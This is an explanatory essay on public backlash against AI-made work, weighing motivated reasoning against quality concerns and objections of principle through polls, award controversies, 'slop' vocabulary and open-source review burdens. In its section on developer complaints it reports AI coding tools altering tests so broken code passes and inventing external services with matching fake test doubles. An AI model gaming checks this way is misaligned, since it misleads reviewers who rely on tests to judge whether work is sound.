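# The backlash against AI work: motivated reasoning or a reasonable response to quality?

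## What the backlash is and what the dispute is about

The AI backlash is public hostility to AI products, to work made with AI, or to the companies behind the technology. It took shape from 2022 onwards, as generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request) came into general use. People express it in opinion polls and everyday speech, and some act on it by cancelling subscriptions, protesting outside city halls, or refusing to vote for a video game because its makers consulted a chatbot.

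Hardly anyone disputes that the hostility exists, but people disagree about what explains it, especially when someone rejects a story, a picture, a program or a research paper because AI was used to make it. Some observers think such people want AI work to be bad and judge it accordingly. Others think they are reacting sensibly to a great deal of bad work. Many critics of AI work say that quality was never their main complaint. The answer matters in practice because it bears on, for example, whether an editor was unfair to an author who admitted to using AI and was then rejected.

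### From the first image generators to late 2026

The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public during 2022, and OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. Many artists were angry when Jason Allen won a digital-art prize at the Colorado State Fair that August with a picture made in Midjourney, and in December artists covered the portfolio website ArtStation with protest images. The wider American public also grew more concerned about AI. The polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) found that nearly all of the rise in concern since 2021 came between December 2022 and August 2023.

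Advertising then put AI-made work in front of people who had not sought it out. Coca-Cola used AI to make three commercials for its 2024 holiday campaign, and artists and viewers attacked them. Alex Hirsch, who created the animated series *Gravity Falls*, criticised the company for not employing human artists. Coca-Cola defended the decision and used AI again in 2025. That same season, McDonald's in the Netherlands closed the comments under its AI-made Christmas advertisement and later took the video down. Viewers also found the advertisement's script, which called Christmas the most terrible time of the year, cynical, so it is hard to know how much of the anger was about AI.

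The clearest case of a withdrawn prize is the video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the studio Sandfall Interactive. In December 2025 it won two prizes at the Indie Game Awards, just after winning Game of the Year at the larger Game Awards. The Indie Game Awards withdrew both of its prizes two days later according to The A.V. Club, or within hours according to GamesBeat. Sandfall had used generative AI for temporary textures early in development. Some of these ended up in the released game, and the studio replaced them within five days of launch.

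Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* reported that the organisers had what they called a "hard stance against gen AI". The game broke their rule, so they passed the prizes to the runners-up. Nothing suggests that anyone on the jury came to think the game was worse after learning how the studio made it.

A consumer boycott in early 2026 had even less to do with quality. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fell out with the US Department of Defense over the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Hours after the dispute came to a head, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a later claim of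 2.5 million. Both totals include people who only shared a post about the boycott, so far fewer people may have actually cancelled. Even 2.5 million would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

In November 2026, nineteen jurors of the Independent Games Festival, whose awards are among the most prestigious for small studios, announced that they would not vote for "any game that uses generative AI in any capacity". *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game That Uses…'* (Plunkett, 2026) lists their reasons, which are harm to the environment, developers' and artists' incomes, users' minds, the supply of reliable information, and the bargaining power of creative workers. They did not cite poor quality. They said these harms are the same whether a studio generates art, music, marketing or code, and acknowledged that many fellow jurors had significant reservations.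 One signatory said there were about 50 jurors in total, so the nineteen may well be a minority.

The pledge immediately affected *Big Walk*, a game its signatories had not been targeting. Its studio, House House, also made *Untitled Goose Game*. *A Tiny Bit of AI Has Created a Big Problem* (Hawking, 2026) reports the studio's estimate that well under 0.1% of the game's code has any connection with AI. The studio gave the example of a fault in how the game drew shadows, which neither its own programmers nor an engineer from Unity, the company that supplies the underlying software, could fix. A chatbot suggested a solution, which the programmers revised heavily until it worked. Players could not detect the chatbot's contribution. Sam Barlow, one of the jurors who signed, called the game a "tricky edge case" and said that much heavier use of AI in other entries had prompted the pledge.

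Street protest has been smaller, at least in the cases that news agencies covered. A photograph accompanying *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) shows a small group calling for restrictions on AI. They stood with signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October 2026, before a council hearing on AI safety. Their demand concerned the danger of the technology rather than the quality of its writing.

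### What the polls measure

The story that ran with that photograph was about a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. The pollsters asked whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Of the respondents, 64% said too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

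Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, had surveyed 3,270 adults in May. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of each.

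The gap between 39% and 64% is largely due to the answer options people were given. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys with random samples for the website Our World in Data and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse, so both groups were much larger than in Gallup's results. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive.

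None of these poll questions is about the quality of AI's work. People can be more concerned than excited because chatbots make mistakes, or because chatbots make so few mistakes that people's jobs look unsafe. Some of the concern assumes that AI will be very capable. Roser cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Gallup also found that Americans were less likely than in 2023 to think AI worse than people at driving, giving medical advice and several other tasks, but about as likely to think it did more harm than good. So a largely negative poll result is weak evidence either that people think AI work is poor or that they refuse to see how good it is.

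### "Slop" and "clanker"

Slop is AI-made content, usually produced in bulk, that people see as low in effort, quality or meaning. Users of forums such as 4chan and Hacker News applied the word to AI material as early as 2022, and the British programmer Simon Willison helped popularize it in May 2024. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose "slop" as their 2025 Word of the Year.

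People use the word "slop" in two ways. Some use it narrowly, to criticize the quality of a picture, and anyone can look at the picture and disagree. Others call any AI-generated image slop, however good it is, to say that AI made it and to express contempt. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a picture is slop while agreeing on everything visible in it.

"Clanker" is an insult for the machine itself. The science-fiction writer William Tenn used it in 1958 to describe robots in films, and in a 2005 *Star Wars* video game it was a soldier's slur for enemy droids. It spread widely in 2025 as a term for everything from delivery robots to chatbots. That year the US senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill that would require call centres to tell callers when they are dealing with an automated agent and to offer them a human.

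Newer terms are aimed at users and companies. A "slopper" is a person who relies too heavily on chatbots, and "Microslop" is a jibe at Microsoft for building its AI assistant into Windows.

### Three targets

These insults have different targets, which people arguing about the backlash often fail to distinguish. Someone can be hostile to AI-made work, to people who use AI, or to the AI industry, and can easily feel one kind of hostility without the others.

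QuitGPT is a good example of hostility to a company. While people were deleting ChatGPT, Claude overtook it as the top app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Those who switched objected to OpenAI's conduct but kept using AI. Data centres attract a separate hostility. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reported a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area (48% strongly and about 23% somewhat), compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that regular AI users are less negative about the technology than other people, but no less negative about data centres.

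The backlash against the director Martin Scorsese was personal. In June 2026, film unions attacked him for promoting a company that sells generative AI. They called it a betrayal, according to the headline of Novinky.cz's *„Je to zrada.“ Odbory cupují oscarového filmaře za podporu AI*. They objected to the endorsement, regardless of what anyone thought of his films. The festival jurors took almost the opposite position. They opposed the games but declared solidarity with developers whose employers make them use AI, and with people who had tried the tools and since changed their minds. House House, whose own game stood to lose from the pledge, said it supported those trying to limit the harm AI does to video games.

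Even hostility to the work itself depends on what the AI did. When asked "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?" (the wording Bentley University gives), 49% of Americans were negative and 19% positive. Yet Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) shows that 75% of the same sample accepted AI for brainstorming and early drafts, provided the business is open about it. A smaller majority, 53%, accepted it for the finished text, images or video. Most respondents, 62%, called AI-generated people and voices unacceptable, whether or not the business disclosed them. Some respondents must therefore dislike AI advertisements but still consider them permissible.

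The charge of bias is easiest to test when people are judging the work, because a researcher can show readers the same poem and change only what they believe about its author. Researchers can't test opinions of OpenAI this way, because they can't change whether it is an AI company while keeping everything else about it the same.

### The terms of the argument

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence differently because one wants a particular conclusion. A football supporter watching a replay, for example, sees a foul when his own team's striker goes down and a dive when the opposing striker does. He may be right that his striker was fouled, but his reasoning is still faulty because he judges the two teams by different standards.

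Label experiments test for that kind of double standard. Researchers show people the same work, vary what they are told about who or what made it, and compare the ratings. Because the work is the same, any reliable difference comes from the label. When disclosing AI use lowers the rating of a work or its author, the drop is usually called the disclosure penalty.

Blind evaluation removes the label, so the judge does not know who or what made the work. Teachers do this when they mark exam papers identified by number instead of name.

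A label experiment can show that a label changed people's ratings, but it cannot show by itself that they were wrong to let it. Suppose two used cars look the same, and a buyer offers less for one of them. If the dealer said that car spent a week under floodwater, the buyer may be using information about faults that may not show yet. The buyer could also be offering less because of the previous owner's religion, which has no bearing on faults, and the lower offer alone doesn't show which reason the buyer had.

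The three positions in the dispute are these:

- Critics of AI work are engaged in motivated reasoning: they want it to be bad, because it threatens their income, status or loyalties, and they would think better of the same work under a human name. (Some who hold this view speak of "AI derangement".)
- Critics are responding to quality: much of the AI work they have met was poor, and they have reasonably come to expect more of the same.
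- Critics object on grounds that good quality would not remove, such as the treatment of the artists whose work trained the systems, the loss of jobs, or the absence of a human author.

The three camps disagree on three questions. One is whether people rate identical work lower when they believe AI made it. If they don't, the accusation of motivated reasoning loses its most direct support. If they do, the accusers can cite the effect, but the other two camps can accept it too. People who blame poor quality can treat the AI label as a warning about quality, and people who object on principle don't judge work only by its visible quality.

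No rating scale can settle whether it is unreasonable to mark a work down because AI helped make it. That depends on what the judge is trying to assess and on how much the work's origin reveals that the work itself does not. A juror who refuses to vote for *Big Walk* as a protest over jobs has made no mistake about the game, but would be mistaken to say that the shadows looked worse because a chatbot had helped with them.

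The remaining question is whether hostility to AI work depends on people's interests or their experience. Motivated reasoning is more likely if the most hostile people are those with the most to lose, and a reasonable response to quality is more likely if they are those who have seen the most bad AI work. These are often the same people. An illustrator who loses commissions to image generators has a strong reason to want the pictures to be bad, but she has probably also looked at more of them, and with a better eye, than almost anyone else. Her hostility alone fits both explanations. To tell them apart, one would need to find people who have either a stake in the outcome or exposure to AI work, but not both.

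## The case that critics are reasoning from motive

Many defenders of AI point out that its critics often stand to lose from it, and some do little more than call those critics hysterical or in denial. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students in the Mind and Morality Lab at Boston University, published a far more careful version of the argument in 2026. Their essay is an "adversarial collaboration", written jointly by people who disagree with one another about AI. They begin by discounting the grand predictions of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies and gain if the public believes them. They then argue that critics have incentives too.

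### From threatened livelihoods to weak arguments

The people most hostile to AI, on this account, are writers, artists, academics and others who make their living from words and ideas. Some are losing commissions. Others find their work harder, such as teachers who have to redesign courses around AI-written essays and editors swamped with AI submissions. Their status is also at risk, because their scarce skills may soon be worth less. Many already distrusted the big technology companies, and their distrust grew when the companies' chief executives aligned themselves with Donald Trump. Kumar and colleagues admit that nobody knows yet whether automation is causing large-scale disruption, but their argument depends only on people fearing it. Anxious and angry people, they say, use whatever arguments against AI they can find and stop checking whether they are good.

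These people don't have to invent the arguments themselves. The essay describes what Dan Williams calls "a marketplace of rationalizations", in which writers compete to supply reasons to people who want to justify a view they already hold, mostly in return for attention and standing. The writers don't have to lie. A columnist can truthfully report that chatbots produce disinformation without asking whether they are more accurate than what their users would otherwise have read, and readers who want to dislike chatbots won't feel that anything is missing.

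Group loyalty then spreads the hostility to people whose own jobs are safe. Once most of a profession opposes AI, opposing it shows moral seriousness and solidarity, and disagreeing invites a pile-on. People can even gain standing by being harsher than everyone else. But this account also includes a more innocent explanation for the same behaviour, which is that believing a criticism is natural and "probably rational" if friends and respected colleagues all endorse it. A person who takes the word of better-informed friends isn't engaged in motivated reasoning, even if the friends are wrong. So on this account, some unknown share of the backlash isn't motivated reasoning.

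As a result, according to the authors, three weak arguments have become standard: that chatbots are too unreliable for serious work, that they are ruining the environment, and that their makers stole the material they trained on. On reliability, the authors accept that chatbots make things up, but argue that what matters to a user is whether she would make more mistakes without one, or with the best human adviser she could realistically get. They add that many critics have only used models that are several years out of date.

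The essay's most suggestive evidence of a double standard, taken from the philosopher Richard Chappell, concerns the charge of theft. Intellectuals and artists used to defend file-sharing, sampling, fan fiction and Sci-Hub (a website that gives away paywalled research papers), and they treated companies with strict views on copyright, such as Disney, as villains. Now many want strict copyright enforced against AI companies. Motivated reasoning would produce this kind of switch. But the essay has no data on whether the same individuals changed their minds, and anyone who did could point to a relevant difference, since people who write fan fiction rarely put the original novelist out of work.

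### What one question to a chatbot costs

The environmental argument is the clearest example of a claim that is true but misleading. Critics often say that a question to a chatbot uses about ten times as much energy as a Google search. Kumar and colleagues accept that ratio, at least against a 2019 figure for the search, but reply that the amount is still tiny. They estimate that one text query uses 0.3 to 3 watt-hours and 10 to 25 millilitres of water and emits 1 to 3 grams of CO2, and say that including the training of the model raises these numbers only slightly. A year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of CO2, while the average American's footprint is about 14 tonnes a year, some 1,300 times as much. Producing one hamburger takes as much water as about 200,000 queries.

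The paper takes these figures from work by Andy Masley, Hannah Ritchie and others, and reports no measurements of its own. Simple arithmetic gives them some support, though. At 1 to 3 grams per query, 11 kilograms a year allows 10 to 30 queries a day, which is a reasonable estimate for one heavy user. The hamburger comparison works out at 12.5 millilitres per query, which is within the stated range.

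The paper's carbon figure of 1 to 3 grams per query looks too high. Even a coal-fired power station emits only about one gram of CO2 per watt-hour, so the electricity for a 0.3 watt-hour query should produce about 0.3 grams at most. The paper also equates one query with driving a car four feet. A typical American car emits roughly 0.3 grams over that distance and would have to drive 13 to 40 feet to emit 1 to 3 grams. Correcting the figure would make chatbots look better, so it doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion.

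Someone who gives up chatbots to shrink her own carbon footprint therefore very probably overestimates the saving. It's much less clear that the per-query numbers resolve concerns about the industry as a whole, or about a data centre planned for someone's town. The authors reply that cement and steel do far more damage, and that YouTube uses 100 times as much energy as all chatbots combined. They take future growth more seriously. Data centres' environmental toll may double or triple within five years, and companies will rely partly on fossil fuels in the near term because data centres run day and night. But they also cite an International Energy Agency projection that AI will save three to four times the emissions its data centres cause, by making other industries more efficient. They conclude that nobody knows the long-run net effect.

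The numbers are also for typed questions, which are no longer the only common way to use AI. In *AI psychosis and Anti-AI psychosis*, Kronis writes as a software developer who uses millions of tokens (fragments of words) a day with AI programming tools. A chatbot's answer is usually a few hundred tokens, so what one text query consumes is a poor guide to what those tools consume.

Even if the "ten times" argument is as bad as the essay claims, its popularity wouldn't by itself show motive. Most people have no feeling for a watt-hour, so ignorance would make the argument just as popular. Showing motive would require evidence that the same people ask for context when a number favours AI but not when it counts against AI, and the essay has none. It does point out that data centres existed for decades and that concern about them spiked only after AI had angered people for other reasons. But AI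 also set off a rush to build more of them, which would have worried environmentalists who had no grudge against chatbots.

### What a motive can discredit

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The "ten times" figure would be just as accurate if everyone who repeats it did so out of fear for their job. Kumar and colleagues say outright that they are not committing this fallacy, and their essay supports them, since they describe the critics' motives and then answer the arguments on their merits.

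A critic's motive matters when listeners have to take the critic's word. If an illustrator who has lost income to AI says that AI pictures are all worthless, someone who knows nothing about pictures has some reason to discount her opinion. But if she points out that the shadows in one picture fall in two directions, anyone can check, and her lost income has no bearing on whether she is right.

The essay quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's quip that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But taxi drivers also knew a lot about carrying passengers, and the essay acknowledges that professors' experience may likewise give them greater knowledge and authority on this subject.

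They also agree with the critics in part. They think AI has little worth in parts of the arts and humanities where creativity and expression matter most. They more or less share the opinion of a reader who finds AI fiction bad, and they do not accuse her of bias. They object to bad arguments against the technology in general.

They list many better arguments against AI. It may leave people less skilled and children less educated, and flattering chatbots may trap users in echo chambers. Users may form attachments that crowd out real relationships, or develop delusions. "Low-quality slop" may flood the culture. AI may also cause mass unemployment, give unchecked power to whoever controls it, or even lead to human extinction. They allow that, on balance, opposing AI development may be right. Someone can therefore accept everything they say about motive and still join the backlash, as long as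 she relies on these arguments instead.

### Denial as a stage of grief

Other writers make the diagnosis without the concessions. Late in 2025 Louis Rosenberg, an AI researcher who heads the company Unanimous AI, wrote in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* that AI is far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier, yet commentators called its output slop and the industry a bubble. He explained this as denial, the first of the "five stages of grief" that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969. In his account, people cannot face losing their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet, so they tell themselves that AI is failing. Rosenberg has himself warned about superintelligence for over a decade, and he objects to denial because he thinks it leaves people unprepared.

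He was right that AI was improving quickly, but his other evidence is weaker. He cited a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their AI spending in 2025. A sceptic could equally cite the first figure, since it suggests that 80% had not yet got such value. The second can't show that there is no bubble, because bubbles also involve heavy investment.

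The polls are a bigger problem for Rosenberg's argument. He wrote that public opinion soured after the mixed reviews of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, but in Pew's surveys, nearly all of the rise in concern came about two years earlier. And if people were in denial about machines surpassing them, they should be telling pollsters that AI is nothing to worry about, but most people in the September 2026 poll that Roser cites were worried about human survival. Denial is a poor description of that worry, though it might still describe some commentators.

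Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, replied to a similar article by Rosenberg with *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published in Mind Matters. He accused Rosenberg of poisoning the well, which means discrediting opponents in advance so that nobody listens to their arguments. He also pointed out that Rosenberg slid from denialism, the refusal to accept established facts despite overwhelming proof, to denial, an ordinary psychological response to bad news. This made anyone who disagreed with Rosenberg seem both wrong about the facts and unwell. Stevens noted that the article named no denialists, and suggested that one would have to claim, for instance, that AI doesn't exist or that AI systems never improve.

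Stevens is right about the slide, but he defines denialism too narrowly. A person can deny a well-supported fact without claiming that AI doesn't exist. Someone who insisted today that AI cannot write working software would be denying an equally plain fact.

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton had already applied the whole grief scheme to AI in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*. He adds a political explanation, that some critics say AI isn't real because saying so signals opposition to capitalism, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues mean by an identity signal. He calls his scheme "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis, and grants that each stage contains some truth. But every possible criticism of AI fits one of the stages, so no criticism could count as evidence against the theory. Doubt is denial, protest is anger, support for regulation is bargaining, and fear of catastrophe is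 depression. The scheme does less harm when people apply it to themselves, as Frost does in *Grief in the AI Age*, where he describes his own reaction and invites readers to compare theirs.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk calls attempts to play down AI "little more than cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He distinguishes journalism that calls AI incompetent, that calls it a "stochastic parrot" (a system that strings likely words together without understanding them), or that says its economic effects are overstated. His main example is Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" in *The New Yorker* and said in the same essay that she had never used ChatGPT. His criticism is fair, because her dislike can't be based on her own experience of ChatGPT's work.

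The charge of denial fits some of Mounk's categories better than others. The first concerns a factual question, and the evidence increasingly supports him. Kronis, who is quite critical of AI companies, dates a marked improvement in AI programming to late 2025 and now has a Claude model write about 80% of the code. The second combines a fact about how chatbots work with a conclusion about what they can do. Mounk accepts the fact but argues that a system that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world regardless of how it works. The third is a forecast. Mounk acknowledges that some distinguished economists share it, and people can't be in denial about something that hasn't happened yet.

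In a reply titled *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer applies the same diagnosis to AI's believers, arguing that the hunger for deliverance through AI is "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". He traces it to widespread dissatisfaction with modern life and to people's habit of believing they live at the most important moment in history, and he lists earlier movements that expected the world to be transformed and were disappointed. Some of his technical claims have aged badly. For example, he wrote that hallucinations were getting worse as models improved, but Kumar and colleagues say they were a bigger problem in earlier models that couldn't search the web. Still, his explanation of the believers is about as plausible as Mounk's explanation of the doubters, and has about as much evidence.

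deBoer also provided an accidental lesson in guessing at motives. He suggested that Mounk had probably handed most of his own writing over to chatbots and felt judged by people like Tolentino who hadn't. Mounk called this libellous. deBoer then added a note saying that he believed Mounk's denial, though he still thought the guess had been a natural one. It probably did feel natural: the motive fitted the behaviour perfectly, and it was false.

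Long before this exchange, the writer Benjamin Riley objected when the journalist Casey Newton lumped AI sceptics into two groups, those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and useless. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) considered several groups of critics, including cognitive scientists, linguists, teachers and writers, and asked whether each believed that AI was fake or that it "sucks". He answered no every time. Teachers, for example, worry that students can use AI to avoid thinking, which they couldn't do if it were fake. Riley chose his own examples, mostly well-informed people, so his list can't show what the average angry commenter believes, but it does show that people can make informed criticisms of AI without denying what it can do.

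By September 2026, the word "denier" was being applied to the other side of the debate. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) uses it to attack people who play down AI's dangers.

### Hysteria, and who might be paying for it

The investor Marc Andreessen was calling critics irrational well before anyone spoke of AI denialism. Shin (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen told an interviewer a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. He likened it to what he called Covid hysteria, and said that people were demanding laws without having tried to make the positive case for AI. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so he had a financial interest in the regulation he was opposing. It's better to ask whether he was right than to ignore him because of that interest, as the standard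 he applied to others would suggest. His claim that critics were "ascientific" doesn't fit well with the fact, which Shin notes, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for regulation the month before.

Cruder versions of this argument have appeared since. Moonlight (2025), in *They Don't Even Know Why They Hate AI*, calls the hatred a primal fear that people later justified with flimsy arguments. Kumar and colleagues propose roughly the same sequence, but Moonlight does not answer the critics' arguments.

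David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attributed the motive to the critics' supposed funders rather than to the critics themselves. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with $1 billion. The claim drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources. Open Philanthropy, by her account the largest donor by far, replied that it sees enormous potential in AI and funds nonpartisan work to manage the risks.

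The funding exists, but the claim about its effect is much weaker. Weiss-Blatt's billion covers efforts to study the risk as well as publicise it, and Roytburg notes that some of Open Philanthropy's money has paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is wrong to treat the whole sum as a publicity budget. Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a group of donors.

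A student who writes about effective altruism told Roytburg that most people's fears, such as cheating, bias and job loss, aren't the ones billionaires talk about. The festival jurors who refused to vote for games made with AI fit his description, since they didn't cite extinction as a reason. Judging by the September 2026 poll, he understated how many people share the fear of extinction. But widespread agreement with a funded message doesn't show that the funding persuaded people.

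*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead accuses large AI companies of exaggerating the technology's dangers to block free rivals. Unlike Sacks, its author concedes that job losses, harm to children and the environment deserve serious attention. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Krugman attributes the hostility to fear, products that companies have made worse, data centres and dislike of technology billionaires, all of which people can encounter without a propaganda campaign.

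### "AI derangement" and "AI psychosis"

The phrase "AI derangement syndrome" copies a joke from American politics. In *Bush Derangement Syndrome is beginning to spread*, Krauthammer (2003), a columnist and psychiatrist, defined that syndrome as "the acute onset of paranoia in otherwise normal people" in reaction to President George W. Bush. He was mocking a particular baseless theory, that Saudi Arabia had warned Bush of the September 11 attacks. Howard Dean, then the leading Democratic candidate for president, had called the theory "interesting" while admitting that nobody could prove it.

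"Trump derangement syndrome" appeared by August 2015, when a columnist in *The American Spectator* used it against Republicans who looked down on Donald Trump. His supporters soon applied it to almost any criticism of him, whether or not the critic held a baseless belief, and his opponents used it for supporters who believed he could do no wrong. In March 2025 Republican state senators in Minnesota introduced a bill that would have classified the syndrome as a mental illness, using wording close to Krauthammer's.

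The AI version has no known author or agreed definition, and it circulates as an informal insult. One example is *AI Derangement Syndrome* (2026), a piece of machine-written marketing copy posted that April with the chatbot's opening apology for being unable to open a link still in place. It describes the term as having already emerged, so the phrase must be older, and it applies the label to hype about AI as well as fear of it. As an accusation of motivated reasoning, "derangement" is worse than "denial", because a speaker can call someone deranged without having in mind any fact that the person is denying.

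Critics of the industry also use a medical term, "AI psychosis", as an insult. It began as a clinical term. *Machine Madness* (2025), a psychiatric case report, describes it as a theoretical condition, first proposed in 2023, in which psychotic symptoms follow from and relate to a person's dealings with AI. The patient also had a substance-induced psychosis, which shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of the AI. In looser use, the phrase means being carried away by AI. Aaron Levie, a co-founder of the software company Box, wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they try a tool, see it work in the easy case, and are too far from daily operations to notice the ten or twenty more things somebody has to do before the result is usable.

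In *On 'AI psychosis'*, Belshaw doubts that words like "slop" and "psychosis" help anyone. The word "psychosis" adds nothing to Levie's point, but his explanation of the executives is better than most explanations applied to the critics. Levie specifies what the executives haven't seen, and one could test his claim by having them finish the job themselves.

Kronis sets "AI psychosis" beside "anti-AI psychosis" and thinks much of the anger is real but misdirected. In Kronis's view, a translator who loses her job should blame the employer who never valued her work. Kronis also describes a small office dispute over two ways of generating PDFs. Kronis built a prototype and measured both methods but failed to persuade colleagues. An AI model then turned the results into a three-page report, which Kronis checked and edited. One response was that everybody knows you can make AI say whatever you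 want.

That could be an excuse motivated by hostility to AI, or it could be a sensible rule of thumb, since Kronis admits that a cheap model will readily make things up. Kronis also suspects that the same colleagues would have ignored a report written by hand. Whatever their motive, they could have checked whether the report was sound by looking at the measurements.

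## The case that critics are responding to quality

Kronis had checked the report before sending it round, but the colleagues had no easy way of knowing that, and checking it again would have taken them time. People who see the backlash as a response to quality start from this problem. They say AI has made it very easy to produce work that looks competent, but not much easier to find out whether the work is sound, a job that usually falls to the recipient. So a manager who groans at another AI-written report may have nothing against AI and may just remember how long the last one took to correct.

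### Cheap to write, expensive to check

The problem is easiest to follow in open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and try to improve. Someone who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which contains the altered code and a description of what it does. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads it, asks questions, and accepts or rejects it.

To send a pull request, a contributor used to have to find the right part of the program, understand it well enough to change it, and get the result to run. A tidy pull request was therefore evidence that its sender had made an effort. Plenty of contributions were bad, but the bad ones often looked bad, and few people had time to send dozens. Now a chatbot can write a tidy change with a fluent description for someone who has never read the program. The maintainer can't tell from its appearance whether anyone has thought about it, so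 they have to review it as if nobody has.

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource because each of them gains from using it while the whole group shares the loss. Here the resource is reviewers' time. A student who sends out twenty unchecked pull requests might get one accepted, which looks good to employers, but reviewers have to read the other nineteen too.

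Many apps and devices rely on curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. In January 2026 the project closed its "bug bounty", a scheme on the website HackerOne that paid people who found security flaws, because a flood of plausible but unfounded AI-written reports was taking up too much of its reviewers' time. Security reports are a particularly bad case of the general problem, because reviewers can't safely ignore a report that might be real, and to show that it isn't they have to trace what the code does. The bounty also rewarded correct reports without penalizing false ones, so anyone with a chatbot could keep guessing. Closing it removed that incentive, but it also removed the reward for people who find real flaws.

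### What developers complain about

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) studied how programmers talk about the problem. In late September 2025 they searched the discussion site Hacker News and three programming forums on Reddit for the exact phrase "AI slop". They collected 1,154 posts and sorted them using 15 labels, such as the burden on reviewers or damage to a program's code. Claude, an AI model, assigned the labels, then one of the researchers checked them all and changed 234.

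Of the posts, 978 received at least one label. The most common topic, in 256 posts, was what leads people to produce slop, such as bug bounties, cost-cutting companies, and public charts of each programmer's activity. The limitations of AI tools came second with 227 posts, and ways of coping with slop came third with 226. These programmers therefore complained about other people's behaviour at least as much as about AI's mistakes.

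One team was receiving 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each on top of their other work. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Others asked contributors what their code did and found that the contributors didn't know. Some faults would have been easy to miss. AI tools altered tests so that broken code would pass them. In one case an AI system invented outside services for a program to connect to, then built imitations of them for testing, so the program and its tests were consistent with each other even though the services didn't exist.

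The search favoured people who were already unhappy, since someone who likes AI code has little reason to write "AI slop". The researchers also left out one thread because it was about using AI successfully. They say that their counts can't show how common these views are among programmers, and that findings about AI tools can go out of date within months. The posts are better evidence of what people complain about. Another reported fault was a change that skipped most of the checks on what each user is allowed to do. An angry programmer may well look harder for faults like this, but whether the change skipped those checks doesn't depend on how the programmer feels about AI.

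### Who pays for the review

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of reviewing code. They were recruited through projects known to receive AI-written pull requests, other established open-source projects, and LinkedIn, and were not selected for having complained. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

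Most respondents (78%) said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, though only 26% called them a major problem.

The researchers also asked how likely respondents would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation, first if a person had written it and then if AI had. In both cases respondents were to assume that it had passed the project's automated tests. They were less willing to accept the AI version of all eight kinds of change:

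| Kind of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

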